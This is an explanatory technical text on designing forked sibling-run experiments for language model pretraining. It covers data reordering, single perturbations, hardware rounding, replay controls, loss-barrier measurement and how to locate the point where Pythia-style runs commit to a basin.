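Image classifiers usually have several sources of noise after a fork. Frankle and colleagues varied both the order of the images and the random alterations to them, and some recipes add dropout. Language model pretraining often lacks the last two, because the text goes in unaltered and many developers have stopped using dropout. *Drop Dropout on Single-Epoch Language Model Pretraining* (2025) found that models that read their data once had lower loss when trained without dropout, and did better on tests of grammar and, after fine-tuning, question answering.

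Changing the data order is also a bigger change when a model trains on its data only once, which *No Train No Gain* (2023) describes as typical of even the largest language models. Two image classifiers with different data orders have seen exactly the same images at the end of every pass, but two language models trained for a single pass will not have seen the same text until the end of the run.

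Siblings share their weights at the fork, so the main sources of noise between them are data order and hardware rounding. A researcher can choose a data order with a seed and repeat it later, but can only suppress rounding errors, because they have no seed.

However, a large source of noise does not necessarily add much to the final difference between models. In *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, runs with different initial weights disagreed only about 4% more when their data order also differed.

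### The same text in a new order

The simplest sibling trains on all of the parent's remaining text in a new random order. By the end, both siblings have trained on the same text, so neither can have an advantage from better data. They differ in which texts shared a batch and which came while the learning rate was still high. A barrier between them shows that these differences in order were enough to separate the runs.

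This comparison is clean only at the end. With a simple reshuffle, halfway through the continuation the siblings have only about half of the text they have read since the fork in common. To compare siblings earlier, it is better to divide the remaining text into blocks and shuffle within each, as *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* does in its byte-level experiments. The siblings will then have read the same text by the end of every block. However, text can't move far from its original position, so this is a somewhat weaker disturbance.

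Shuffling should also preserve any deliberate order in the parent run. OLMo 2 switches to a different mixture of text for its annealing stage. Shuffling across that boundary would move some annealing text into the main stage, so the siblings would differ from the parent in curriculum as well as in the random order of their data.

### Fresh text from the same distribution

Alternatively, one sibling can continue on the parent's remaining text while another trains on new text from the same source. This adds a difference in content, which makes the comparison closer to one between two laboratories that collect similar but not identical data. It is therefore better for testing whether a second laboratory's model would end in the same basin. Reordering is better for isolating the effect of chance within one run.

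At any single step the two designs are much alike, because reshuffled and fresh text both provide random batches from the same distribution. They differ over the whole continuation, because only reordered siblings eventually train on each other's text. Fresh text may therefore produce slightly higher barriers, but nobody seems to have compared the two.

The supply of unused text also limits this design. A standard Pythia run leaves about 34 billion of the Pile's 334 billion tokens unused, enough for roughly 16,000 steps. A sibling could therefore finish the run entirely on unused Pile text only if it forked after about step 127,000, or 89% of the way through. The barrier should also be measured on text that neither sibling was trained on, because each sibling would have an advantage on its own training text.

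### One small change to the weights

Both of these designs add noise at every step after the fork. A barrier could therefore mean that the network was very sensitive at the fork point, or that thousands of later disturbances added up. Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, separate the two by disturbing the network once and keeping everything afterwards identical. Their procedure has five steps:

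1. Choose starting weights $\theta_0$, either random or from a pretrained model.
2. Train the network to step $t$, which gives $\theta_t$.
3. Copy it and add a perturbation to one copy, so that $\theta'_t=\theta_t+\sigma\varepsilon$.
4. Train both copies to step $T$ with the same batches, the same random draws and deterministic arithmetic.
5. Measure how different the two finished networks are.

As a check, they ran the procedure without a perturbation and got two exactly identical networks.

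They used two kinds of perturbation. A batch perturbation points along the average gradient of $b$ randomly chosen training examples, which is a direction that training might well have taken:

$$\hat\varepsilon_{\text{batch}}=\frac{1}{b}\sum_{i=1}^{b}\nabla\ell(x_i,y_i;\theta_t).$$

A Gaussian perturbation adds an independent random number to each weight. For a weight in layer $l$, which receives $n_{l-1}$ inputs from the layer before,

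$$\hat\varepsilon_i^{(l)}\sim\mathcal N\!\left(0,\ \frac{2}{n_{l-1}}\right),$$

where the second number is the variance. (The paper calls it the standard deviation, but the variance is what matches the standard initialization that the formula is meant to copy.) They then rescale either kind so that $\varepsilon$ is about as large as the network's weights were at initialization. A perturbation with $\sigma=0.01$ is therefore about 1% of the size of the initial network.

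#### What a single perturbation says about ordinary noise

Kwok and colleagues argue that their method gives a lower bound on the instability of ordinary training. Let $\mathcal T(\theta,\xi)$ be the network that results from training $\theta$ with noise $\xi$, and let $d$ measure the difference between two networks. For two independent samples of noise, $\xi$ and $\xi'$, they claim that

$$\mathbb E\big[d(\mathcal T(\theta,\xi),\mathcal T(\theta+\varepsilon,\xi'))\big]\ \ge\ \mathbb E\big[d(\mathcal T(\theta,\xi),\mathcal T(\theta+\varepsilon,\xi))\big].$$

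In words, two copies that start slightly apart should end at least as far apart under different noise as under the same noise. This is plausible, but they don't prove it. They point out that small differences can grow exponentially in systems of this kind and outweigh the effect of any further noise, but in their own experiments neither the distance between the networks nor the barrier grew exponentially.

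A direct comparison supports the claim better. One set of siblings differed by a single batch perturbation, scaled to the size of one step's ordinary noise, and the other had independent noise from step $t$ onwards, as in the original experiment. The single perturbation gave lower barriers, as the bound predicts, but the comparison covers only small image classifiers.

If a perturbation the size of one ordinary step produces a barrier, siblings with different data orders should have one too. The lack of a barrier after such a perturbation doesn't rule one out for those siblings, because their noise continues. A perturbation much larger than ordinary noise can produce a barrier where a new data order would not.

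#### Results for image classifiers

In the main experiments, Kwok and colleagues trained ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 for 25,000 steps, with a learning rate that rose over the first 2% of training and then fell linearly. A batch perturbation of $\sigma=0.0001$ at initialization produced a large barrier. They then applied perturbations of that scale to smaller and smaller shares of the weights. Even changing about one weight in a million by roughly a ten-thousandth of its typical initial size, which is well below hardware rounding noise, produced a barrier.

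The same perturbations produced much smaller barriers when applied 0.5% of the way through training (about step 125), while the learning rate was still warming up. Halfway through training, only perturbations of about 10% of the initial network's size produced any barrier. Stability therefore kept increasing long after the early point at which Frankle and colleagues found ResNet-20 could withstand ordinary noise.

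At initialization, Gaussian and batch perturbations both produced high barriers, so the direction of the perturbation made little difference. Later in training, networks withstood Gaussian perturbations better than batch perturbations of the same size. Random noise in the weights is therefore a poor substitute for a new data order, since siblings could look committed when perturbed with noise even if a new data order would still separate them.

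Kwok and colleagues also checked whether the separated networks were the same network with its internal units in a different order. Matching up the units did not lower the barriers, although a better matching method might. Pairs with higher barriers also tended to represent the same images more differently in their last layers, and even pairs with no barrier did not represent them identically.

#### Warm-up, width, batch size and Adam

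Lengthening the warm-up from 2% to 20% of training made ResNet-20 more stable, and switching from SGD to AdamW made it less stable. A wider, shallower network with a similar number of weights was the most stable, but width and depth changed together, so the result does not show that width alone helps. Adding the long warm-up to this network made it even more stable but did not remove the barriers for perturbations at initialization.

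The paper contradicts itself on batch size. The main text reports that larger batches improve stability, but an appendix reports that they raise the barrier. *Disentangling Linear Mode Connectivity* (Altıntaş, Bachmann and colleagues, 2023) found no significant effect of batch size in small networks, so its effect looks unsettled.

Altıntaş and colleagues trained siblings from the same random weights with different data orders, and their results suggest that Adam's effect depends heavily on the learning rate. For a network with one hidden layer on MNIST, Adam with a learning rate of 0.005 gave an error barrier of 2.9 percentage points on the training images. Warming up the learning rate over the first 5% of training reduced the barrier to 0.2 points, and lowering the rate to 0.001 removed it even without a warm-up.

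Differences in learning rate complicate comparisons between Pythia sizes. All of the models use Adam with a short warm-up, but the peak learning rate of the largest models is about an eighth of the 70M model's. If the larger models commit earlier, their lower learning rates could be the reason.

#### Results for language models

In the language experiments in *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok and colleagues took checkpoints from different stages of pretraining, fine-tuned two copies of each on a new task, and perturbed one copy during fine-tuning. They did not continue pretraining from any of the checkpoints.

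The first set of checkpoints came from MultiBERT, a public collection of retrained versions of BERT, an older language model that fills in missing words. The checkpoints were from 20,000, 200,000 and 2 million steps (the end of pretraining), and each was fine-tuned on five language-understanding tasks. Perturbations early in fine-tuning consistently led to larger barriers than later ones. But longer pretraining did not consistently make fine-tuning more stable. On two of the tasks, QNLI (whether a passage answers a question) and RTE (whether one sentence follows from another), the final checkpoint had the largest barriers of the three.

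They speculate that the final checkpoint had overfitted to its pretraining data and become brittle, and cite its lower accuracy on these tasks before fine-tuning. That evidence is weak because the accuracies before fine-tuning range from 44% to 54% on tasks where guessing gives about 50%, and after fine-tuning the final checkpoint was the most accurate of the three on both tasks.

The second set came from OLMo-1B, a predecessor of OLMo 2 1B, after 4 billion, 1.5 trillion and 3 trillion tokens. They fine-tuned each checkpoint for 5,000 steps on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Barriers were again higher for earlier and larger perturbations and for later pretraining checkpoints.

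Image classifiers mostly showed the opposite. When a ResNet-50 was transferred between CIFAR-100 and CIFAR-10 after long pretraining, perturbations of up to 1% of the initial network's size left barriers of 0.01 nats or less. The language results are based on less evidence, with three checkpoints per model and averages over two runs.

The fine-tuning results are a reason not to assume that more training always makes a network harder to disturb, but they don't show that pretraining itself becomes less stable as it goes on. The two copies shared all of their pretraining up to the chosen checkpoint, and the barrier between them was in the loss on the new task. A sibling-run experiment on Pythia would instead introduce the difference during pretraining and measure the barrier on pretraining text.

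### Hardware rounding alone

If changing one weight is enough to separate two runs, rounding errors might be too. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the result of a sum can depend on the order of the additions. In 16-bit half precision, for example, numbers just above 2,048 are spaced 2 apart. Adding 1 to 2,048 gives 2,048, and so does adding another 1, but adding the two 1s together first gives 2,050.

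A GPU splits each large sum among thousands of parallel threads, and the order in which it combines the parts depends on the chip's design and on small delays in its memory. Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024), in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, found that training gave different results on three types of NVIDIA GPU even with the same software version, the same random seed and deterministic settings turned on. Those settings can make training repeatable on one type of GPU but not across types.

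Summers and Dinneen (2021), in *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, measured how much rounding matters by varying one source of noise at a time. They trained a small ResNet on CIFAR-10 a hundred times for each source. The table gives the average share of test images on which two of the finished networks disagreed.

| What differed from the start of training | Disagreement |
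|---|---|
| Initial weights | 10.7% |
| Data order | 10.6% |
| Rounding errors | 10.5% |
| One weight, by the smallest possible amount | 10.6% |
| All ordinary sources together | 10.7% |

A small language model gave a similar result, with 17.3% disagreement for different initial weights and 17.7% for the smallest possible change to one weight. Summers and Dinneen argue that training amplifies any early difference to about the same size, whatever its source. This would also explain why a new data order adds so little to the disagreement between runs that already have different initial weights. On MNIST, however, the change to one weight caused only about half as much disagreement as the ordinary sources together.

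Summers and Dinneen also trained networks identically for a while before introducing noise. When the noise began at epoch 50 of 500, accuracy still varied between runs nearly as much as when it was present from the start. This result and the sharp early drop in barriers that Kwok and colleagues found can both be true, because siblings can share a basin and still differ in their answers. Summers and Dinneen measured the networks' performance but not the barriers between them.

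The kind of noise should therefore matter least near the beginning of a run, when any disturbance may be enough to change the basin, and near the end, when perhaps no ordinary disturbance is. In between, the commitment point could come earlier for rounding errors than for a new data order, but no one has yet measured that gap for a language model.

### The replay control

A *replay control* is a sibling restarted from the checkpoint with nothing changed on purpose. It trains on the parent's remaining text in the same order and with the same settings. If the restart were perfect and the arithmetic identical, it would reproduce the parent exactly. Any distance between them comes from flaws in the restart, such as missing optimizer state, or from differences in hardware and software.

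The first part of this check is cheap. Pythia has a checkpoint every thousand steps, so a researcher can replay the run from one checkpoint to the next and compare the result with the published weights. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, use a suitable measure for a different purpose, checking a developer's claims about what a model was trained on. If $W_0$ is the first checkpoint, $W_1$ the parent's next one and $\hat W_1$ the replayed version, the reproduction error is

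$$r=\frac{\lVert\hat W_1-W_1\rVert}{\tfrac12\left(\lVert\hat W_1-W_0\rVert+\lVert W_1-W_0\rVert\right)}.$$

The ratio $r$ is the distance between the two versions divided by the average distance they travelled. An exact replay has $r=0$. Two runs that travel equally far in unrelated directions have $r=\sqrt2\approx1.41$.

No standard threshold for $r$ defines when a restart is good enough for a barrier test. A reordered sibling trained over the same thousand steps would give a value to compare it with. If the replay has an $r$ of 0.05 and the reordered sibling has 0.8 (invented numbers), the restart adds little compared with the noise under study. If the two values are close, the researcher should look for a fault before running full continuations.

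A small $r$ after a thousand steps does not guarantee that the replay will stay near the parent, so it is also useful to run the replay to the end of training. If it ends with no barrier between it and the parent, but the reordered siblings have a barrier between them, the new data order produced a barrier that rounding and restart errors did not.

A barrier between the full replay and the parent is harder to interpret, but a second replay on the same machines helps. If the two replays are connected to each other but not to the parent, the likely cause is the restart or the change of hardware and software. If there is also a barrier between the two replays, rounding errors alone can change the basin at that fork point, and a barrier between reordered siblings could not be attributed specifically to the order of the text.

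Making a replay exact is harder. Srivastava and colleagues did it across three types of GPU, including for fine-tuning GPT-2, a language model with 117 million weights. Their method computes in higher precision than the model needs and records which way the original run rounded in close cases, so that the second run can copy it. The original run has to keep this record during training, so the method can't exactly replay a parent run that finished without one.

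### Which siblings to train at one fork point

The following set separates the main explanations for a barrier. All of these siblings should run on the same machines with the same code.

| Sibling | What changes | Reason to include it |
|---|---|---|
| Replay | Nothing on purpose | Comparison with the parent measures restart and hardware errors |
| Two reordered siblings | Order of the remaining text, with a different seed for each | They measure the effect of ordinary training noise |
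| One-batch sibling | Only the first batch after the fork | Comparison with the replay shows whether the network amplifies one ordinary disturbance |
| Second replay | Nothing on purpose | It measures rounding alone, if the arithmetic is not deterministic |
| Fresh-text sibling | The text itself | It tests whether the particular sample of text matters, where enough unread text remains |

The essential runs are the replay, which keeps the parent's data order, and the two reordered siblings, which each use a new one. Any two of these runs differ in data order but share their hardware and restart procedure, so they give three fair comparisons. If there is only enough compute for two continuations, a replay and one reordered sibling still give one fair comparison and a check against the parent.

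The one-batch sibling adapts the method of Kwok and colleagues to Adam. Swapping a batch changes both the weights and the optimizer's running averages, as ordinary noise does, whereas adding a gradient to the weights leaves the averages unchanged. The one-batch sibling is most informative when the reordered siblings have a barrier between them, because it then helps show whether a single step could have caused the split or whether continuing noise was needed.

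A second full replay is useful only if the machines' arithmetic varies between runs. To check this, a researcher can start two replays, stop both after a hundred steps and compare their weights. If every weight matches, the arithmetic is probably deterministic on those machines, and a second full replay would only duplicate the first.

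## Measuring the barrier and locating the commitment point

Measuring the barrier between two finished siblings takes far less computing than training them, but several choices in the measurement can move the commitment point. For one parent, the procedure has six steps:

1. Choose the end point before training, normally the parent's last step, and train every sibling to it.
2. Measure each sibling's loss on held-out text and check that the losses nearly match.
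3. Mix the weights of two siblings in a series of proportions from 0 to 1.
4. Measure the loss of each mixture on the same held-out text.
5. Take the highest loss on the line and subtract a baseline calculated from the siblings' own losses.
6. Repeat for the other pairs of siblings, and then at other fork points.

The mixture has to cover every weight, including the token embeddings, biases and normalization scaling factors as well as the large matrices. Mixing is safest in 32-bit arithmetic. Li and Shen (2026), in *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers*, mixed pairs of Pythia models at seven sizes and had to use 32-bit numbers for the 14M and 70M models because 16-bit arithmetic was unstable.

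Every mixture should be evaluated on the same text because some documents are much harder to predict than others, and this variation cancels when the losses are compared. Banaei and colleagues found a standard deviation of 0.0075 nats between documents for OLMo's annealing runs. With that much variation, a thousand documents would be enough to estimate the average difference in loss to within about 0.0005 nats. Mixtures may vary more than this, but a barrier of 0.01 nats should still be measurable.

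Runs can also be compared at matched performance instead of at a fixed last step. *Mapping the Emergence of Regularization-Driven Dynamics in Grokking* compares runs at the first checkpoint where each reaches 95% test accuracy. This makes sense when a perturbation can delay learning substantially. Siblings of a language model, however, usually finish with similar losses even at a fixed step, which also keeps them at the same point in the learning-rate schedule.

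### Mean or sloped baseline

With a sloped baseline instead of the siblings' mean loss, the barrier is

$$B_{\text{sloped}}=\max_{0\le\lambda\le1}\Big[L\big((1-\lambda)\theta_A+\lambda\theta_B\big)-\big((1-\lambda)L(\theta_A)+\lambda L(\theta_B)\big)\Big].$$

At mixing proportion $\lambda$, the two baselines differ by $|\tfrac12-\lambda|\cdot|L(\theta_A)-L(\theta_B)|$. They are equal at the midpoint and differ by at most half the gap between the siblings' losses.

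The choice of baseline hardly matters for large barriers, but it can decide the result for small ones. Li and Shen's two 14M models differ in loss by 0.18 nats, but the loss on the line between them peaks at the midpoint, so the barrier is 9.89 nats with either baseline. If the line had no hump, the mean baseline would still give a barrier of 0.09 nats.

The sloped baseline is therefore the better default near the commitment point. Calculating both baselines is still useful, because a disagreement between them means the siblings' losses do not match well enough. If one sibling ends 0.1 nats worse than the others, the researcher should look for a spike in its training loss before interpreting its barriers.

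Neither version of the barrier can be negative, because the line includes its two endpoints. A mixture can be better than both siblings, which is why Ai2 averages its annealing runs, but the barrier can't show this. Taking the highest of many slightly noisy values also pushes the result up a little. Reporting the midpoint's loss minus the siblings' mean, alongside the barrier, avoids both problems.

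### How fine the grid has to be

Researchers have tested quite different numbers of mixtures. Li and Shen used 11 points including the ends, *BUMP* used 25, Frankle and colleagues used 30, and the grokking paper used 51. A coarse grid is a problem only if the loss has a narrow peak between two grid points.

*BUMP*, short for "Brief Unexpected Mid-Interpolation Peak", reports small improvements in accuracy near the ends of the line, at proportions of about 0.1 and 0.9. These peaks appear mainly after the researchers have matched the internal units of two separately trained image classifiers. For very wide ResNet-20 networks, accuracy rose by about 0.18 percentage points with matching. Without matching, it did not rise on average at the same kind of fixed proportion. The paper gives no reason to expect narrow spikes in loss halfway along the line, and it notes that the barrier usually peaks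 near the midpoint.

Li and Shen's results give a rough estimate of the error from a coarse grid. Between their two 6.9B models, the loss is 5.77 nats at a proportion of 0.4, 6.32 at 0.5 and 5.72 at 0.6. If a peak of that shape fell midway between two grid points 0.1 apart, the measured barrier would be too low by about 0.14 nats, or 4%. With grid points 0.2 apart and none at 0.5, it would be too low by about 15%.

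An error of 4% does not matter for a barrier of 0.05 nats, so 11 points are enough for a first pass. A researcher can then add four or five points around the highest one. This also helps locate an off-centre peak, as in Li and Shen's pair of OLMo-7B models, where the highest loss was at 0.4.

### Why the 2% margin does not carry over

Frankle and colleagues' margin of two percentage points is a share of images, but a language model's loss is measured in nats, and there is no single way to convert between them.

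One could read the two-point margin as 2% of the loss, which is 0.056 nats for a model with a loss of 2.81 nats. Or one could scale it to the gap between the model's final performance and guessing. ResNet-20 had a final error of 8.3% on a task where guessing gives 90%, so two points were 2.4% of that gap. A language model that gives equal probability to each of about 50,000 tokens has a loss of 10.8 nats, and 2.4% of the gap between 2.81 and 10.8 is about 0.2 nats. This second margin is more than three times the first, and it is a large increase in loss. In Li and Shen's tests on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, Pythia-410M and Pythia-1B differed by 0.28 nats.

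Error also differs from loss in that it depends only on a classifier's top guess. If the probability of the right class falls from 0.9 to 0.6 and it remains the top guess, the error does not change, but the loss rises by 0.41 nats. The error of Frankle and colleagues' mixtures levelled off at random guessing, but loss can keep rising past that point. The midpoint between the two 14M Pythia models has a loss of 14.9 nats, far worse than giving every token the same probability, because the mixture gives wrong tokens high probability.

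### A threshold from controls

A threshold is easier to defend if it is based on control pairs from the model under study, some that should be connected and some that should not.

Replays set the low end of the barrier scale, because a barrier between two replays on the same machines reflects only rounding and the measurement itself. They should start from a late fork, such as 90% of the run, since rounding alone may send two replays from an early fork into different basins. The barrier between them would then reflect the model's sensitivity to rounding and couldn't serve as the zero baseline. If the machines' arithmetic is deterministic, late siblings that differ in a single batch are a more useful control.

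Independently initialized PolyPythias runs supply the high end of the barrier range. The ten runs at each size give 45 pairs without new training. Nobody appears to have published barriers for those pairs, but Li and Shen's results give a good indication of what to expect. They mixed the standard version of each Pythia size with the version trained on deduplicated text and measured the loss on WikiText.

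| Pythia size | Mean loss of the two models (nats) | Highest loss on the line (nats) | Barrier (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14M | 5.02 | 14.90 | 9.89 |
| 70M | 4.17 | 10.07 | 5.90 |
| 160M | 4.21 | 10.49 | 6.28 |
| 410M | 3.15 | 8.15 | 4.99 |
| 1B | 2.87 | 7.47 | 4.60 |
| 1.4B | 2.84 | 8.75 | 5.91 |
| 6.9B | 2.58 | 6.32 | 3.74 |

These pairs are an imperfect control because their training text differs in content as well as order. Li and Shen describe the models as independently trained, but the step-0 checkpoints of each pair are worth comparing. If the starting weights were the same, the pairs would be siblings forked at initialization and trained on different data.

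Suppose replays of Pythia-160M gave barriers between 0.002 and 0.006 nats, and PolyPythias pairs gave barriers between 6.0 and 6.6 (invented numbers). Thresholds of 0.02 and 0.2 would both be safely above the replays and far below the independent pairs. The controls therefore rule out thresholds that are too strict or far too lenient, but they leave a wide range in between.

A researcher can choose a threshold within that range by using the losses at the parent's checkpoints to convert the barrier into training time. If the parent's loss at step 110,000 was 0.05 nats above its final value, a barrier of 0.05 nats means the worst mixture performs like the parent with 33,000 steps still to go. The researcher can then decide how much lost training is too much and set the threshold there. Since this is partly a matter of judgement, it is best to report the commitment point for two thresholds,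 such as 0.02 and 0.2 nats. If both give nearly the same step, the choice between them is unimportant.

The high end also matters for comparing model sizes, because a barrier of 0.05 nats is 0.5% of Li and Shen's barrier between independent runs at 14M and 1.3% of it at 6.9B. Dividing each barrier by the one between independent runs of the same size gives a relative measure. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* similarly divides the predictive spread between forked runs by the spread between runs with different starting weights and data orders. Both the barrier in nats and the relative barrier are worth reporting, because they could rank two sizes differently.

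Even a well-chosen threshold applies only to loss. *Entropic Confinement and Mode Connectivity in Overparameterized Neural Networks* also measured curvature, or how sharply the loss rises around each point on the line between siblings. In image classifiers, the middle of the line could have low loss but high curvature. This curvature barrier persisted for later forks than the loss barrier did, so those networks committed later when judged by curvature.

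### Late forks and the learning-rate schedule

Barez and colleagues describe a forked-run experiment as varying a single factor between continuations. However, the checkpoint's maturity, the number of remaining steps and the learning rate all change from one fork point to the next, so siblings forked late may stay close only because they had little opportunity to separate.

For Pythia, the effect is larger than the number of remaining steps suggests. The table is calculated from Pythia's cosine schedule, ignoring the short warmup. The last column is the sum of the learning rate over all remaining steps, which is a rough upper limit on how far Adam can still move a weight.

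| Fork point | Steps left | Learning rate at the fork, as a share of the peak | Share of the summed learning rate left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | 98% | 82% |
| 25% | 75% | 87% | 57% |
| 50% | 50% | 55% | 24% |
| 75% | 25% | 23% | 7% |
| 90% | 10% | 12% | 2% |

Siblings forked halfway through training have half the steps left but only a quarter of the possible movement. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* cites a similar problem as its reason for not measuring how predictive spread changes over the training of public model families such as Pythia. Their learning rate varies, and they have no clean checkpoints taken after a cooldown.

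#### A constant rate before annealing

One remedy is to use a parent trained at a constant learning rate until a short annealing phase at the end. Siblings forked anywhere in the constant phase then start at the same rate and go through the same annealing. Pythia used a different schedule, so this remedy requires a new parent.

Using the same learning rate at each fork may not equalize everything either. *The Stability of Singular Distribution* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) analyses how a transformer's weight matrices change during training. For a simplified one-layer model, it bounds how much one step can change the relative sizes of a matrix's singular values, which measure how strongly the matrix stretches its input in different directions. The bound is proportional to the learning rate divided by the overall size of the weights. The paper assumes that the weights keep growing. If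 they do in a real run, the same learning rate has a smaller relative effect at a later fork.

#### Equal continuation length

Another option is to train every pair for the same number of steps after the fork, say 20,000, followed by a short annealing phase. This takes much less compute than training early forks to the end. With a constant learning rate, it also gives every pair the same opportunity to separate. On Pythia's own schedule, pairs forked at different points would still train at different learning rates.

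Training each pair for only 20,000 steps after the fork gives a commitment point for that length of training, which could be earlier than the one for the whole run. A pair forked at step 1,000 would end as two immature models at about step 21,000, and a barrier might appear only later.

#### A reset schedule

Frankle and colleagues tried resetting the schedule and training for a full-length run after every fork, which made no visible difference on CIFAR-10. For Pythia, this would take a lot of compute and run out of fresh text. A fork at 50% followed by a full run needs 450 billion tokens, but the Pile has only 334 billion, so any fork after about 11% of the run would have to repeat some text.

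Raising the learning rate back to its peak also disturbs the siblings much more than training disturbed the parent at that stage. At 90% of the run, the peak is eight times the parent's rate. If there is still no barrier between the siblings, that is strong evidence that the parent had committed. But a barrier doesn't rule out commitment, because the high rate could have pushed the siblings out of a basin that the parent would never have left under its own schedule.

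#### A cheaper check on existing siblings

A researcher using Pythia can get some of the same information without any of these changes by saving the early siblings partway through their runs and comparing early and late forks at the same summed learning rate since forking. Siblings forked at 50% of training receive about as much summed learning rate over the rest of the run as siblings forked at step 2,000 receive in their first 19,000 steps.

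If the early pair already has a barrier when its summed learning rate matches the late pair's, the late pair had a similar opportunity to separate, and its lack of a barrier more likely comes from the maturity of the checkpoint. If the early pair has no barrier yet, the late pair's result is weak evidence about commitment. The early siblings should be annealed briefly before the comparison, because their learning rate at that point is still close to its peak. Nobody appears to have tested this check, and the summed learning rate only approximately measures the opportunity to separate.

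### Where to place the first forks

If a language model commits early, as image classifiers do, evenly spaced forks would waste runs and probably miss most of the fall in the barrier. Forking at every 10% of a Pythia run, for example, would leave no forks between step 0 and step 14,300. Existing measurements of Pythia suggest better steps to fork from.

Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, measured how closely separate training runs agree. They used five PolyPythias seeds at each size from 14M to 410M and compared the probabilities that the models assign to the next token. Their measure was the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two models give identical probabilities and grows as they differ. They found four phases:

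| Training steps | Agreement between seeds | What the models are learning |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to about 16 | Nearly constant | Almost nothing; all tokens get similar probabilities |
| 16 to 256 | Rises sharply | How common each token is, regardless of context |
| 256 to 2,000 | Falls sharply | To use the context |
| From 2,000 | Rises slowly in larger models | To make better use of longer contexts |

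Surprisingly, the runs become less alike between steps 256 and 2,000 even though every run's loss keeps improving. The larger models then slowly become more alike again, but the smallest hardly do, and end training about as far apart as they began. Disagreement is most persistent on rare words, where the finished models differ more than they did at initialization.

These results make steps 256 to 2,000 an obvious place for forks. If the runs differ because each has settled on its own way of using context, siblings forked before this phase might end up in different basins, while siblings forked after it might stay in the same one. But Fehlauer and colleagues compared runs that never shared weights and did not measure barriers. Two runs can agree closely at step 256 because both have learned the same word frequencies, even if a model built from a mixture of their weights would not work at all.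 The phases therefore suggest where to look for the commitment point but do not predict it.

Warmup makes this period harder to interpret. Pythia's learning rate peaks at about the time the divergence phase ends, and Fehlauer and colleagues warn that warmup may have affected the patterns they found. If the barrier fell sharply at about step 2,000, the cause could be what the model had learned or the end of warmup. Training a new parent with a longer warmup would help to separate the two. If the barrier then fell later, as the longer warmup ended, the schedule would be the more likely cause.

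Other measurements also suggest that commitment happens in the first few thousand steps, but they show later changes too. Zhang and colleagues found that the relative sizes of the singular values settled at around step 1,000 in GPT-2 Small, just as the loss stopped falling quickly, although the weights kept changing long afterwards. van der Wal and colleagues compared each PolyPythias model's answers to multiple-choice questions with its own final answers. Agreement rose until about step 1,000, stayed level until about step 10,000, and rose again until the end of training. A first sweep should therefore include some forks well after step 10,000.

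### An example with five forks and a bisection

Suppose a researcher forks Pythia-160M at five steps, trains three siblings from each to the end of the run, and sets the threshold at 0.05 nats. The barriers in this example are invented.

| Fork step | Share of the run | Reason for choosing it | Mean barrier (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | Shared starting weights only | 5.80 |
| 256 | 0.2% | Seeds agree most closely | 5.10 |
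| 2,000 | 1.4% | End of warmup and of the divergence phase | 1.40 |
| 16,000 | 11% | After the early period of fast learning | 0.02 |
| 72,000 | 50% | Check on a much later fork | 0.01 |

The barrier crosses the threshold somewhere between steps 2,000 and 16,000. There are 13 other checkpoints in that interval, but bisection needs only about four of them. Each new fork goes roughly in the middle of the remaining interval. Because the barrier probably changes faster at earlier steps, it makes sense to use the middle on a logarithmic scale:

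1. The middle of 2,000 and 16,000 is about 6,000. The barrier there is 0.30, so the crossing is later.
2. The middle of 6,000 and 16,000 is about 10,000. The barrier is 0.04, so the crossing is earlier.
3. The middle of 6,000 and 10,000 is about 8,000. The barrier is 0.09, so the crossing is later.
4. Only step 9,000 remains. The barrier is 0.06, so the crossing is between 9,000 and 10,000.

This gives a commitment point of step 10,000, or 7% of the run. However, if barriers at the same fork typically vary by 0.02 between pairs, 0.06 and 0.04 are too close to tell apart. In that case, the last fork added little, and it is fairer to report the commitment point as between steps 8,000 and 10,000.

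#### When the barrier does not fall steadily

Bisection assumes that once the barrier falls below the threshold, it stays there. Suppose instead that the barrier is 0.03 at step 6,000, rises to 0.20 between steps 8,000 and 12,000, and falls below 0.05 again from step 13,000. The five forks of the first sweep would give the same results. The first bisection would measure 0.03 at step 6,000, and the search would continue between steps 2,000 and 6,000, so it would never test the steps where the barrier returns.

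The search would still find a real crossing, because it always keeps one fork above the threshold and one below. But the usual reading of the result, that the basin is fixed from that step onwards, would be wrong, because siblings forked at step 10,000 would still separate.

This possibility is worth taking seriously because Kwok and colleagues found that longer pretraining did not always make later fine-tuning more stable. A loss spike or a change in the data mixture during pretraining could also make a model easier to disturb for a while.

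Adding two or three forks on the later side after the bisection partly guards against this. In this case, a fork at step 10,000 would have exposed the problem. If the barrier returns, the researcher should report both the earliest connected fork and the earliest fork after which no tested pair has a barrier. The definition used here selects the earlier fork, but claims that a run's outcome is settled depend on the later one.

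### How many parents and siblings are enough

A clear barrier between one pair of reordered siblings is enough to show that data order could still change the basin at the fork, provided that replays from the same fork are connected. Showing that data order could no longer change the basin is harder, because a few siblings may end up in the same basin by chance.

Suppose a fraction $q$ of all possible siblings would end in one basin and the rest in another. The chance that $n$ siblings all end in the same basin, so that the experiment finds no barrier, is $q^n+(1-q)^n$.

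| Siblings trained | $q$ = 10% | $q$ = 20% | $q$ = 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 82% | 68% | 50% |
| 3 | 73% | 52% | 25% |
| 5 | 59% | 33% | 6% |
| 10 | 35% | 11% | 0.2% |

If sibling runs split evenly between two basins, a single pair will still land in the same basin half the time and look committed. Five siblings would usually reveal an even split, but about a third of the time they would miss a basin that one run in five enters. A sibling-run experiment of practical size can therefore show that most siblings end up connected, but it cannot rule out occasional exceptions.

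The number of siblings matters more than the number of pairs. Five siblings give ten pairs, but each sibling belongs to four of them, so one unusual run can produce four barriers. Error bars that treat the ten pairs as independent will be too narrow. Resampling whole siblings gives better error bars. It is also better to list the individual barriers, since a mean of 0.10 could come from ten barriers of about 0.10 or from four of 0.25 and six of zero.

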